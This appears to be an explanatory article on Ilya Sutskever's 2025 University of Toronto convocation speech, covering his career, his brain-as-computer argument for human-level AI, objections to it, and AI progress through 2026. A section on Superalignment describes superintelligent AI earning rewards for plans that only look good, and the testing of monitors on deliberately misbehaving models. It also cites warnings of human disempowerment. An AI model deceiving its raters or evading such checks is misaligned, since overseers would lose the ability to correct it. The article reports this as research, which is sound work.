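# Ilya Sutskever's 2025 University of Toronto convocation speech

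## The speaker, the occasion and the speech in outline

On 6 June 2025 the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever received an honorary degree from the University of Toronto and spoke for about ten minutes at its convocation (graduation ceremony). Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and later Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which aims to build safe AI far more capable than people. He told the graduates that AI will one day do everything people can do, argued for this briefly based on the nature of the brain, and asked them to pay attention to the technology because it would affect their lives whether they liked it or not.

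Sutskever presented no new research. According to The Decoder's news report on the speech, *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*, he relied on his own intuition instead of technical detail. Much of the interest in the speech therefore comes from who gave it.

### From Toronto to OpenAI

Sutskever, born in 1986 in the Soviet city of Gorky, grew up in Israel and moved to Canada with his family at 16. The University of Toronto admitted him to its mathematics programme straight from Grade 11, a year before the end of secondary school. He earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics there in 2005, then a master's in 2007 and a doctorate in 2013, both in computer science.

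Sutskever's doctoral supervisor was Geoffrey Hinton, who worked mainly on neural networks and won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. *Ilya Sutskever, a leader in AI and its responsible development*, a University of Toronto news article from the day of the ceremony, retells Hinton's story of how they met. Sutskever knocked on his door and asked to join the laboratory. Hinton gave him a paper to read and found that Sutskever's first reactions to it were ideas that had taken experts a long time to reach.

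A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, loosely inspired by the brain. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives from other units, giving some connections more weight than others, and passes on a result. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the strengths of these connections. It runs the network on examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts each connection slightly to reduce the error. With enough training and data, the network can label a photograph or continue a sentence, although nobody has written down the rules for doing so.

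In 2010, as a student, Sutskever described a neural network that continued a passage of text in the style of Wikipedia. The university now calls it a crude forerunner of ChatGPT. He became known for AlexNet, which he built in 2012 with Hinton and a fellow student, Alex Krizhevsky. AlexNet was a neural network that learned from a purpose-built database to identify objects in photographs, far more accurately than competing methods. Its success with only two consumer graphics cards drew many researchers to neural networks and showed them what hardware to use for training.

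Google then bought the small company that Hinton had set up around this work, and Sutskever joined the research group Google Brain. There he helped develop sequence-to-sequence models, which are networks that turn one string of symbols into another. These models became the basis of machine translation. He also contributed to AlphaGo, the program that beat a professional player at the board game Go.

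At the end of 2015 he left Google to co-found OpenAI. Elon Musk, another of its founders, played a large part in persuading him, according to Fortune (2023). Sutskever served as research director and later as chief scientist while OpenAI built the large language models that power ChatGPT. These models are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. He also had a central role in the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer.

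Sutskever worked on neural networks before most of the field did, and his bet on them succeeded several times, so his opinion about what such systems can learn deserves attention. His record is weaker evidence that he can predict when they will learn it, and weaker still that he can predict how the rest of society will respond.

### The removal of Sam Altman and the founding of SSI

Outside his field, Sutskever was best known in 2025 for his part in the brief removal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. OpenAI's board then had six members: Altman, Sutskever, the company's president Greg Brockman, and the independent directors Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Most of what the public knows about Sutskever's motives comes from testimony he gave after the Toronto speech, in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI.

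Sutskever told the court in May 2026 that he had discussed removing Altman with the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, "for a long time", according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The three independent directors asked him for supporting material, and he sent them a 52-page memo with screenshots that came mostly from Murati. He sent it to no one else because he feared that Altman would make the discussions disappear if he learned of them. According to Fortune (2026), Sutskever confirmed on the stand that he wrote the memo, which accused Altman of setting his executives against one another and of a "consistent pattern of lying". On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman and announced that he had not been consistently candid with it.

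The decision held for only a few days. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would not survive unless Altman came back. Sutskever publicly expressed regret for his part in the board's actions and signed a letter supporting Altman's return. He later said he had been trying to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman resumed his post, and Sutskever left the board.

The testimony suggests that the attempt to oust Altman was mainly about his conduct, although commentators have often treated it as a fight over the dangers of AI. investingLive (2025), a financial news site that covered the Toronto speech, cited it as a sign of how deeply Sutskever worried about AI's effects. The memo's main charges concerned honesty and management, and Toner testified that there was no single cause, only a pattern of behaviour that involved Altman's candour and his resistance to the board's oversight.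 Safety was an indirect concern. Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", and he included the creation of safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities) among such goals. He has also called the board's process rushed, and admitted that he did not check some of what Murati told him with the people concerned.

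The work he chose is better evidence of his concern with safety. In July 2023, four months before the dismissal, OpenAI announced that he would co-lead a project called Superalignment. It aimed to work out within four years how to make superintelligent AI act as people intend. Superintelligent AI means AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. Jan Leike, the project's other leader, resigned within hours, saying he had lost trust in the company's leadership on safety.

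In June 2024 Sutskever founded SSI with Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. The company planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Its founders said they would advance their systems' capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. By spring 2025 investors valued SSI at more than $30 billion, although The Decoder noted that it had no product or revenue. Gross was still chief executive on the day of the speech. Sutskever took over about a month later, when Gross left for Meta.

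The valuation makes sense only if a company can build superintelligence within an investor's time horizon. Sutskever therefore had a financial and reputational stake in the future he described to the graduates. That is a reason not to treat his confidence as independent evidence, though it does not weaken his argument.

### The honorary degree

The University of Toronto announced the degree well before the ceremony. *U of T to confer honorary degrees* (2025), which the university's news list dates to 27 February, named six recipients, of whom Sutskever was the only scientist. The others were Janet Ecker, a former finance minister of Ontario; the lawyer Patricia Jackson; the filmmaker Zacharias Kunuk; the television and film director Alan Taylor; and David Wilson, who had spent his career in banking and financial services. The university republished the announcement on its fundraising campaign's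 website on 9 May.

All six honourees were to address graduating students, so Sutskever's speech was a routine part of the occasion. His audience was new graduates and their guests. This setting explains much of the speech's form, including the personal advice and the single sentence of argument where a technical audience would have expected more.

Sutskever received an honorary Doctor of Science, his fourth degree from the University of Toronto. In February the university said the award was for his global impact as a scholar and his leadership in AI. By June it had added his "outstanding service as an advocate of safe and responsible AI". The university could cite SSI and its founders' promise about safety in support of this. The university's article goes straight from his achievements at OpenAI to his departure, without mentioning the attempt to remove Altman.

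### The order of the speech

The university posted a recording on YouTube on 8 June. It lasts about ten minutes, and the remarks on AI begin a little over a third of the way through, at 3:35, according to Jim Shimabukuro, editor of *ETC Journal*, who published some of the longest extracts.

Sutskever began by thanking the university and Hinton, and recalled that Toronto was doing "the best AI research" anywhere when he was a student, as quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Ilya Sutskever speech on receiving honorary degree from University of Toronto*. He then recommended a state of mind in which one accepts reality as it is and tries to improve it, without dwelling on past mistakes. Turning to AI, he claimed that "we all live in the most unusual time ever", and said that AI had already changed what it means to be a student and was starting to change work. He described today's systems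 as good enough to suggest what may come but still deficient in many ways. He predicted that AI will do all the things that people do, basing this on a comparison between the brain and a computer. He gave a loose range of years for when this would happen and predicted a period of very fast progress afterwards. He closed by calling AI in some sense the greatest challenge humanity has ever faced, and urged his listeners to use the best current systems, watch what happens and find the energy to solve the problems that arise.

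Published quotations from the speech differ slightly in wording. In Shimabukuro's version, AI "will do all the things that we can do". investingLive has "all of the things", and The Decoder includes a false start, "all of our... all the things", which suggests its transcription is close to the spoken words. Near the end, Shimabukuro has "your life will be affected by AI", where the other two have "is going to be affected". None of these variants changes the meaning. Shimabukuro's extracts and The Decoder's report have identical wording for the sentences on which the argument depends, that the brain is a biological computer and that a digital computer should therefore be able to do the same things.

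### Possible, and going to happen

Sutskever made two kinds of claim about AI, and he moved between them so quickly that a listener could mistake them for one. When he asked why a digital computer could not do what a brain does, he was making an in-principle claim, meaning a claim that something is possible, regardless of when or whether anyone will do it. His statement that "the day will come" was a forecast, a claim that something will happen, with or without a date.

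Human-level AI could be possible without ever being built. An engineer may be sure that a tunnel under the Bering Strait is possible and still doubt that anyone will ever dig it. To conclude that human-level AI will be built, one must also assume that researchers will find a method that works, that they will have enough money and computing power to carry it out, and that no government or catastrophe will stop them first. A comparison between brains and computers, even a correct one, does not establish any of these assumptions.

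Different evidence also counts against each claim. The in-principle claim would be false if some human ability depended on a process that no digital computer could reproduce. Ten years of stalled research would refute a forecast that AI will match people within ten years, but not the in-principle claim. A forecast with no date is the hardest to test, because events can confirm it but no particular year without success can refute it.

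The Decoder reported this part of the speech under a heading about superintelligence, but the sentence it quotes there, about AI doing "all the things that we can do", describes AI that would equal people, whereas a superintelligence would far surpass them. Someone could accept that sentence and still doubt that SSI, or anyone else, will build a superintelligence.

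## Why Sutskever thinks AI will do everything people can

After predicting that AI would one day do everything people can, Sutskever asked how he could be so sure. "The brain is a biological computer," he answered, according to The Decoder's transcription, "so why can't the digital computer, a digital brain, do the same things?" He called this the "one sentence summary" of his case. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about the idea for about seventy-five years, and Sutskever had relied on a more detailed version of it since early in his career.

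### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the sentence contains three premises and a conclusion:

1. The brain produces all human abilities.
2. What the brain does to produce them is computation.
3. A digital computer can carry out any computation that a brain can.
4. Therefore a digital computer can have all human abilities.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so anyone who rejects it has to say which premise is false.

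The second premise rests on what philosophers call computationalism, the view that thinking is a form of computation and so depends on the process rather than the material that carries it out. A wooden abacus and a silicon calculator, for example, both add. Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of the digital computer in the 1930s, said in 1952 that it was of no interest that the brain has "the consistency of cold porridge", as quoted in Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021). In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues say computationalism was a founding assumption of cognitive science, but they deny that engineers could produce human-like AI by training it on data.

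The premise about digital computers goes back to another idea of Turing's. In 1936 he described a universal machine, which can follow any step-by-step procedure, given a description of it and enough memory and time. An ordinary computer is a universal machine with limited memory. Brains do not obviously work in separate steps, since the voltage in a neuron varies continuously, but a computer can approximate continuous change very closely by taking small enough steps. Engineers simulate airflow over a wing this way. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed as a physical principle that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. He had a quantum computer in mind, but an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one, though far more slowly. The principle fits known physics, but nobody has proved it.

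### What "all the things" covers

Sutskever put his claim in terms of learning, saying that "anything which any one of you can learn, the AI could do as well". His argument works best for learned abilities, because learning a language or a method of proof changes the brain. It also covers abilities that people hardly have to learn, such as seeing depth, because the brain produces those too.

The argument applies less well to physical work, because the brain decides what to do and controls movement, but the rest of the body has to carry it out. A computer with all of a plumber's skill could not tighten a joint without a robot body about as dexterous as a human one. Whether engineers can build such bodies at a useful price is a separate question that can't be settled by facts about the brain.

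Conscious experience is the hardest case for Sutskever's argument. Feeling pain is arguably something that happens to people rather than something they do. Sutskever spoke of doing and learning, and in the published extracts he did not claim that AI would feel anything, so his conclusion could be true of machines with no inner life. But some human acts, such as sharing a friend's grief, may be genuine only if the person feels something. To include those, he would need the much more disputed view that the right computation is enough to produce experience.

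### From "can" to "will"

Sutskever gave the comparison with the brain as his reason for being sure that "the day will come", but his forecast also depends on people finding a workable method and carrying it through. He came closest to defending that premise when he predicted that AI would keep getting better "slowly but surely, or maybe not so slowly", as excerpted by Shimabukuro. That prediction doesn't explain why the improvement should continue until AI can do everything people can.

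Sutskever could have supported his argument with facts about the human brain, which weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on roughly 20 watts, and evolved without a designer. Engineers therefore know that the laws of physics allow a compact, low-power system with human abilities, at least in living tissue, but they do not know how long it will take to build a digital one. Similarly, birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people had a powered aeroplane, in 1903.

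### The ten-layer argument

In December 2024, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Sutskever presented a numerical version of the brain argument. He had used it for about a decade. In his essay *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*, he wrote that human neurons fire at most 100 times per second. In an interview published in *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries* (Beyer, 2015), he also argued that because neurons are slow but perception is fast, networks of moderate depth can perform perceptual tasks.

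The argument starts from the fact that a person can recognise an object in about a tenth of a second. A neuron can fire at most 100 times a second, or 10 times in that tenth of a second. A signal travelling from neuron to neuron can therefore pass through only about ten stages, however many neurons work in parallel. A layer in an artificial network is a group of units that work at the same time and pass their results to the next group, so it corresponds to one stage. If an artificial unit can do what a neuron does, a wide enough ten-layer network with the right connections can do anything a person does in a tenth of a second.

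This reasoning influenced his research. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview recorded before the Covid pandemic, he recalled that James Martens had trained a ten-layer network from scratch in 2010. Sutskever concluded that a large network trained on enough labelled images "must succeed", and worried mainly about whether he would have enough computing power. In 2012 AlexNet, which had eight layers, proved him right about images. This is some evidence for the argument, although a network can recognise objects without doing it the way a brain does.

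The argument's weak point is its assumption that artificial and biological neurons are equivalent. Sutskever told Fridman that he had thought the two were probably not very different, and had decided to "just assume it is and roll with it". A commentator on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), described this assumption and then called the argument "extraordinarily dubious".

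In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) offer a way to estimate how different biological and artificial neurons are. They used a detailed computer simulation of a rat's pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell in the cortex (the brain's outer layer). They fed the simulated cell random patterns of input and recorded, to the millisecond, when it fired. Then they trained artificial networks of various sizes to predict the firing from the input. Accurate prediction required a network of five to eight layers, or about 1,000 artificial neurons in most cases, according to Quanta Magazine. Much of the difficulty came from one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor, whose response depends on the voltage that nearby inputs have already produced. When the researchers removed it from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer (a layer between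 input and output) was enough.

If one neuron is equivalent to five to eight layers, matching ten stages in the brain would take 50 to 80 layers. Timothy Lillicrap, a researcher at DeepMind, similarly told Quanta Magazine that an image-recognition network with 50 layers might be equivalent to ten real neurons. Sutskever's figure of ten layers would then be several times too low, but engineers were already using networks with more than 50.

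The estimate is uncertain. In their 2020 preprint, Beniaguev and colleagues describe their measure as an upper bound, because a smaller network might do equally well and their training might have failed to find it. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) designed an artificial unit with several slowly fading memories, as a real neuron seems to have. It matched the same simulated cell with about 8,000 parameters (adjustable numbers such as connection strengths), while the earlier network had about 10 million. The depth needed also depends on the accuracy required. According to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, the earlier network does almost as well with four layers as with seven.

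The estimate may also be too low. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay pointed out to Quanta Magazine that the study compared one model with another. Nobody can yet record everything that goes into and comes out of a real neuron, so a living cell may do more than the simulation. Human neurons may also be more complicated than those of rats. Segev, London and others measured how badly an artificial network imitated models of 12 human and 12 rat neurons (PsyPost, *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*). The human neurons were significantly harder to imitate (Steigman, 2026, *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power*).

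These differences affect how large and expensive a network that imitates the brain would be. Imitating all of the brain's nearly 100 billion neurons would take about a million trillion parameters at 10 million per neuron, but about 800 trillion at 8,000 per neuron. Both figures are crude, since neurons differ and those of one type could share many parameters. An AI may also not need to copy the brain cell by cell to do the same tasks. Because the estimate changes more than a thousandfold with the choice of artificial unit, claims that a network of a given size is equivalent to a brain deserve little weight.

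The experiment has no bearing on whether a digital computer could, in principle, do a brain's work. The simulated neuron was already a program on a digital computer, and the researchers only replaced it with another program. If neurons are more complicated, a digital brain would have to be larger and need more computing power, but it would not be impossible. The experiment also could not prove that every real neuron is computable, because the researchers never tested a real one.

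### An immaterial soul

Someone who believes that an immaterial soul does the thinking can reject the premise that the brain produces all human abilities. On this view, the soul uses the brain as a tool, and a copy of the brain would have no soul to use it.

In 1950 Turing considered the objection that thinking requires a soul, and replied partly on theological grounds that an all-powerful God could give a soul to a machine. There is also evidence that specific abilities depend on the brain. Damage to a small region can take away a person's speech and leave much else intact, and an anaesthetic can stop thought altogether. A believer may answer that the soul acts through the brain, so brain damage would block its abilities even if the soul were unharmed. But if the soul affects what people do, it must make neurons fire when the physical causes in the brain would not, and neuroscientists have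 found no such firing. The believer must also explain which abilities need a soul, since computers without one already play Go and translate. Consciousness is the obvious candidate, but Sutskever's claim does not depend on AI being conscious.

### Simulating a mind and having one

In "Is the Brain a Digital Computer?" (1990), the philosopher John Searle challenged the premise that the brain computes. He argued that a physical object computes only if somebody interprets its states as symbols, whereas a stomach digests food whatever anyone thinks about it. With a free enough choice of interpretation, one could describe the moving molecules in a wall as running the word processor WordStar. If Searle is right, calling the brain a computer is a choice of description and doesn't explain how the brain works.

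David Chalmers and other philosophers have replied that a system runs a program only if its parts have the right causal connections and would have behaved differently if the input had been different. A computer running a word processor would have shown a different letter if the user had pressed a different key, but nothing comparable is true of the wall. By this stricter standard, whether a brain carries out a particular computation is a matter of fact.

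Searle's better-known objection is about understanding. In 1980 he imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room, using a rule book to answer Chinese messages by the shapes of their characters. People outside think a Chinese speaker wrote the answers, but the man understands none of it. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

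The comparison works for rain but not for every activity. A simulated calculator really adds, because addition produces information and the user receives it. Much of what people do for a living also produces information. A correct translation, for example, is useful whether or not the translator understood it. Searle also accepted in 1990 that a computer could simulate the operations of the brain, which is most of what Sutskever needs for a claim about what AI can do. Searle's objections are much stronger against the claim that such an AI would have a mind.

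Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that human-level AI is mathematically impossible, because people and their brains are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. They reject the appeal to Deutsch's principle. They also stress that people act in open-ended, "non-ergodic" environments, where even a very long record of the past may not represent the future, so a model based on that record may fail.

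People have to deal with the same environments, though, and they also learn from a limited past. An AI also does not have to predict exactly what a particular person will do in order to work as well as that person. Meteorologists cannot forecast the weather for a given day next year, but their simulations produce realistic weather. Anyone who claims that AI cannot match people therefore has to explain why no model can behave competently, not only why no model can predict exactly. The explanation also must not apply equally to the brain.

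### Can AI learn human behaviour from data?

Even if a program with all human abilities is possible, someone has to find it. Developers of neural networks search for it by training on data, and van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have proved that this is intractable for human-like cognition, meaning that the time required grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish. If they are right, their result undermines the premise that people will find such a program, at least by training on data, though it doesn't refute the claim that a digital computer can do what a brain does.

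Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer who can draw samples of human behaviour, each a pair of a situation *s* and a behaviour *b*. The engineer has to find a program *A*, below a set length, that satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε

Here *B* is the set of possible behaviours and *B*ₛ is the set that suits situation *s*. A behaviour chosen at random would be suitable with probability |*B*ₛ| / |*B*|, and ε is a small margin above that, so the engineer only has to do slightly better than chance and can fail some of the time.

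To show that even this is too hard, van Rooij and colleagues connected it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives examples labelled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either a short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and must work out which is true. They argued that a fast method for learning human behaviour would solve this problem, because one could run it on the examples and check whether the resulting program beats chance. But Perfect-vs-Chance belongs to a class of problems that most computer scientists believe no fast method can solve. If those computer scientists are right, the fast learning method cannot exist either.

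Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this proof. Van Rooij and colleagues meant to discuss data about human behaviour, but their proof requires a method that can learn from practically any data a computer could efficiently generate, which is more than anyone needs. Human behaviour is highly structured (chess players, for example, make legal moves), and a method might exploit that structure while failing on the artificial data of Perfect-vs-Chance.

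Guerzhoy used ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which Sutskever and his colleagues trained AlexNet, to illustrate the problem. If one replaces "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels" in the proof, every step still holds, and the conclusion is that no network can feasibly learn to label the photographs. But AlexNet did learn to label them, partly because its design suited natural images, and the proof does not account for such built-in advantages.

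Closing the gap would be hard, because someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and then show that this behaviour in particular is hard to learn. There are cases that no system could learn, such as messages that a person has encrypted with a secret random key, but failing on those would hardly count against an AI. Guerzhoy did not prove that human behaviour is learnable, and he agreed with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI inevitable. So the mathematics neither rules out nor supports Sutskever's forecast.

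### Hinton on digital and biological intelligence

Sutskever argued from a similarity between brains and computers. His former supervisor, Hinton, has emphasised the differences, which led him to a more dramatic conclusion. In 2023, Hinton gave a talk at Toronto on whether digital intelligence will replace biological intelligence, as the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* describes.

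Hinton's main point is that a digital network stores what it has learned as numbers, which its owner can copy exactly to another machine. Thousands of copies can train on different data and then combine the changes to their connections, so that each copy gains what all of them learned. A person's knowledge depends on the connections of one particular brain and is lost when that brain dies. People can pass on only some of it, slowly, through language. Hinton has called the brain's approach "mortal computation", and he grants that its very low power use is a large advantage. He also suspects that the usual training procedure for neural networks may be a better way to learn than whatever the brain does, because language models hold far more general knowledge than any person does, with far fewer connections.

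If Hinton is right that brains and artificial networks learn so differently, the ten-layer argument is less reliable, since it treats their neurons as interchangeable. But his comparison strengthens the case for AI that surpasses people by giving a reason it might, which Sutskever's sentence about the brain does not. Sutskever had told Fridman that artificial networks have "very important advantages over the brain", though he added that the brain vastly outperforms them in other ways. Copying can only pass on what a network has already learned, so Hinton's comparison does not show that current training methods can give AI every human ability.

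## The path he expected, and what has happened since

In his speech, Sutskever gave a rough timeline and path to human-level AI, which his comparison between brains and computers does not include. He expected AI to improve from its flawed state in 2025 until it could do everything people can, perhaps within ten years, and then to greatly speed up research and economic growth. Eighteen months later, there is enough evidence to check the early part of this path.

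### From "evocative" AI to AI that does everything

Sutskever called the AI of 2025 "evocative", according to The Decoder. It was good enough to let people imagine a far more capable system, but still "so deficient". He later gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an example of such a deficiency in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025). A programmer asks a model to fix a bug, and the model apologises and introduces a second one. When the programmer points out the second bug, the model apologises again and brings back the first.

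He expected such systems to keep improving, slowly or "maybe not so slowly", until they could do everything people can. He suggested that this might take three, five or perhaps ten years, or until 2028, 2030 or 2035, but gave no probabilities for these dates. The Decoder reported that he considered the direction clear but the timing uncertain.

Sutskever said AI would do all the things people can do, "not just some of them, but all of them". One lasting exception would therefore make the forecast wrong, and success at a single task is only a step towards fulfilling it.

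### Why progress might then become extremely fast

The last stage begins when people put this AI to work. Sutskever mentioned more research, faster economic growth and more automation, and predicted that progress would become "really extremely fast for some time at least".

The main reason to expect this is that AI research is one of the things people do. An AI with all human abilities could help design a better AI, which would be better at research and could help design the next. This feedback loop is called recursive self-improvement. A similar loop could occur in the economy if the money AI workers earned paid for computers to run more of them.

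Such a loop does not have to speed up, because researchers tend to use up the easy ideas first, and each new generation of AI can require more research than the last. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months to develop, and each generation doubles the speed of research. If every generation required the same amount of research, the second would take six months, the third three, and any number of generations would fit into 24 months. If each required twice as much research as the one before, every generation would take 12 months, and progress would stay steady even though AI did more and more of the work.

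Partial automation has another limit. If AI did half of the research instantly, people would still need as long as before for the other half, so research would go at most twice as fast. In general, if AI does a fraction *f* of the work, the maximum speed-up is 1/(1 − *f*), so automating nine-tenths of the work would make research at most ten times as fast. This is a good reason to expect the fastest progress only after AI can do nearly everything. Even then, experiments would need computing time and new chip factories would take years to build.

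Sutskever told Patel he thought rapid economic growth was likely once companies could deploy AI that learns quickly, but its speed was hard to predict because the world is "really big" and different parts of it move at different speeds. He also doubted that a million copies of himself would achieve a million times as much, since research benefits from people who think differently.

Patel suggested a route to superintelligence that requires no AI researchers. Copies of one model could learn every job in the economy and pool what they had learned, much as Hinton described. The resulting model would have more knowledge than any person, even if its method of learning never improved.

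### The greatest challenge and the greatest reward

Sutskever said that overcoming the challenge of AI "will also bring the greatest reward", as Shimabukuro quotes him. In the published extracts, he did not say what the reward would be or how people would know they had overcome the challenge. He called the effect on work and careers the "current level of challenge" and said the real challenge was that AI is "really unprecedented and really extreme", which describes the size of the change but not what might go wrong. He came closest to naming a danger when he mentioned "very profound issues" in making sure AI systems do not pretend to be something they are not.

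Sutskever had been much more specific two years earlier. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), he and Jan Leike warned that superintelligence could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". They thought superintelligence could arrive before the end of the decade and said nobody knew how to control it.

They were concerned that the usual way of making AI behave well depends on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a system is much more intelligent than its raters, they may reward a plan that only looks good, which would train the system to produce more like it.

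Sutskever and Leike proposed to build an AI about as good as a human researcher at this problem, and then run it on a very large scale. Other AI systems would help people judge its work and would search its behaviour and inner workings for signs of trouble. To test these checks, the team would deliberately train badly behaved models and see whether they were caught. The plan relied on the same feedback loop as the last stage of the speech, except that AI would speed up safety research. It could therefore fail if AI became good at making more powerful systems before it became good at making them safe.

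OpenAI promised the project a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The project's deadline would have fallen in July 2027, but the team did not last that long. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) describes the team as defunct.

In November 2025 Sutskever summed up the danger: "The whole problem is the power." He told Patel that he now cared more about releasing AI gradually, because people, including most AI researchers, find it hard to imagine a powerful system until they see one. He wanted some limit on the power of the strongest systems but did not know how to impose it. He also predicted that AI companies would become "much more paranoid" about safety once their systems felt powerful.

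There has been some movement in that direction. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as OpenAI's chief scientist, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI published an account of how AI was speeding up its research that same weekend.

### What Sutskever thought was missing

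The interview with Patel is the best guide to how Sutskever expected AI to get from its 2025 state to human level. He did not think existing methods would be enough.

Sutskever divided recent history into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. During the age of scaling, companies learned that larger networks trained on more data with more computing power were reliably better. This made scaling a fairly safe investment, and most companies pursued it. But the supply of text is finite, and he did not believe that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform what AI can do. He expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out".

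Sutskever thought the most fundamental problem was generalisation, or how well a system handles cases unlike those it was trained on. He said models generalise "dramatically worse than people". To explain why they still do well on tests, he compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He thought models resemble the first student, partly because companies design training exercises with the published tests in mind.

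People also need far less practice than AI models. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. One explanation is that evolution has already given people much of the ability they need. Sutskever accepted this for vision and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. It is less convincing for mathematics and programming, which are too recent to have shaped our evolution. He concluded that people probably have a better general method of learning.

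He also repeated the brain argument, taking human learning as proof that a machine could learn this way. He admitted that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which could be an obstacle. It would also weaken the assumption behind his ten-layer argument. He said he had many opinions about what the better method might be, but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them in detail.

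The Decoder noted that Sutskever had already said in late 2024 that the old approach to scaling had reached its limits. So when he told the graduates that AI would keep getting better, he was probably counting on new ideas as well as larger computers.

### Two ranges of dates

Patel asked Sutskever when to expect a system that could learn as well as a human and become superhuman as a result. "I think like 5 to 20," he answered, meaning years. Counted from November 2025, that is 2030 to 2045. The range in the speech was 2028 to 2035, which overlaps with this one but ends ten years earlier.

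The two forecasts differ slightly. In the speech Sutskever described AI that does everything people do, while in the interview he described AI that can learn to do everything but would still have to learn each job. He compared it to a "superintelligent 15-year-old" who knows little but is eager to start work as a programmer or a doctor.

The difference between the forecasts depends on what Sutskever meant would happen in 5 to 20 years. If he meant the first appearance of the learner, AI that does everything would come later, and he had become more cautious than the numbers suggest. But Patel's question also mentioned becoming superhuman, which is harder than matching people. If the 5 to 20 years include that, both forecasts could be right. The only safe conclusion is that he allowed for a longer wait in November than in June.

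### AI progress by late 2026

AI improved quickly after the speech, most clearly in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. Credit for the solution is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

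In December an unreleased Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026). Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every bounded linear operator on a certain infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself. The model constructed an operator that does not, in a five-page proof.

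These results support "maybe not so slowly", and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model is like a student who has only memorised techniques. They are weaker evidence about how well models generalise across different kinds of work. A computer can check a mathematical proof, which gives a model a clear signal to learn from, but many jobs offer no similar signal. The proofs also don't show how much practice the models needed, which was a large part of Sutskever's complaint.

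AI research is a better test of the last stage of his path. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, that its agents completed without help about 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). OpenAI said that people were still central to the work.

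Poor generalisation would explain this unevenness, though the coding tasks may simply be harder. The figures also show that the stages of Sutskever's path overlap, since companies started using AI for AI research without waiting until it could do everything.

It is less clear whether this has started the feedback loop, and Google DeepMind has given two different accounts. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal measure of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. At the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind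 chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements could be true. If research keeps getting harder, AI might contribute a great deal and still only keep progress at its usual pace, as in the example where every generation takes 12 months. To show that the loop has begun in Sutskever's sense, a company would need evidence that AI's contribution is accelerating progress, not just that AI is writing a growing share of the code.

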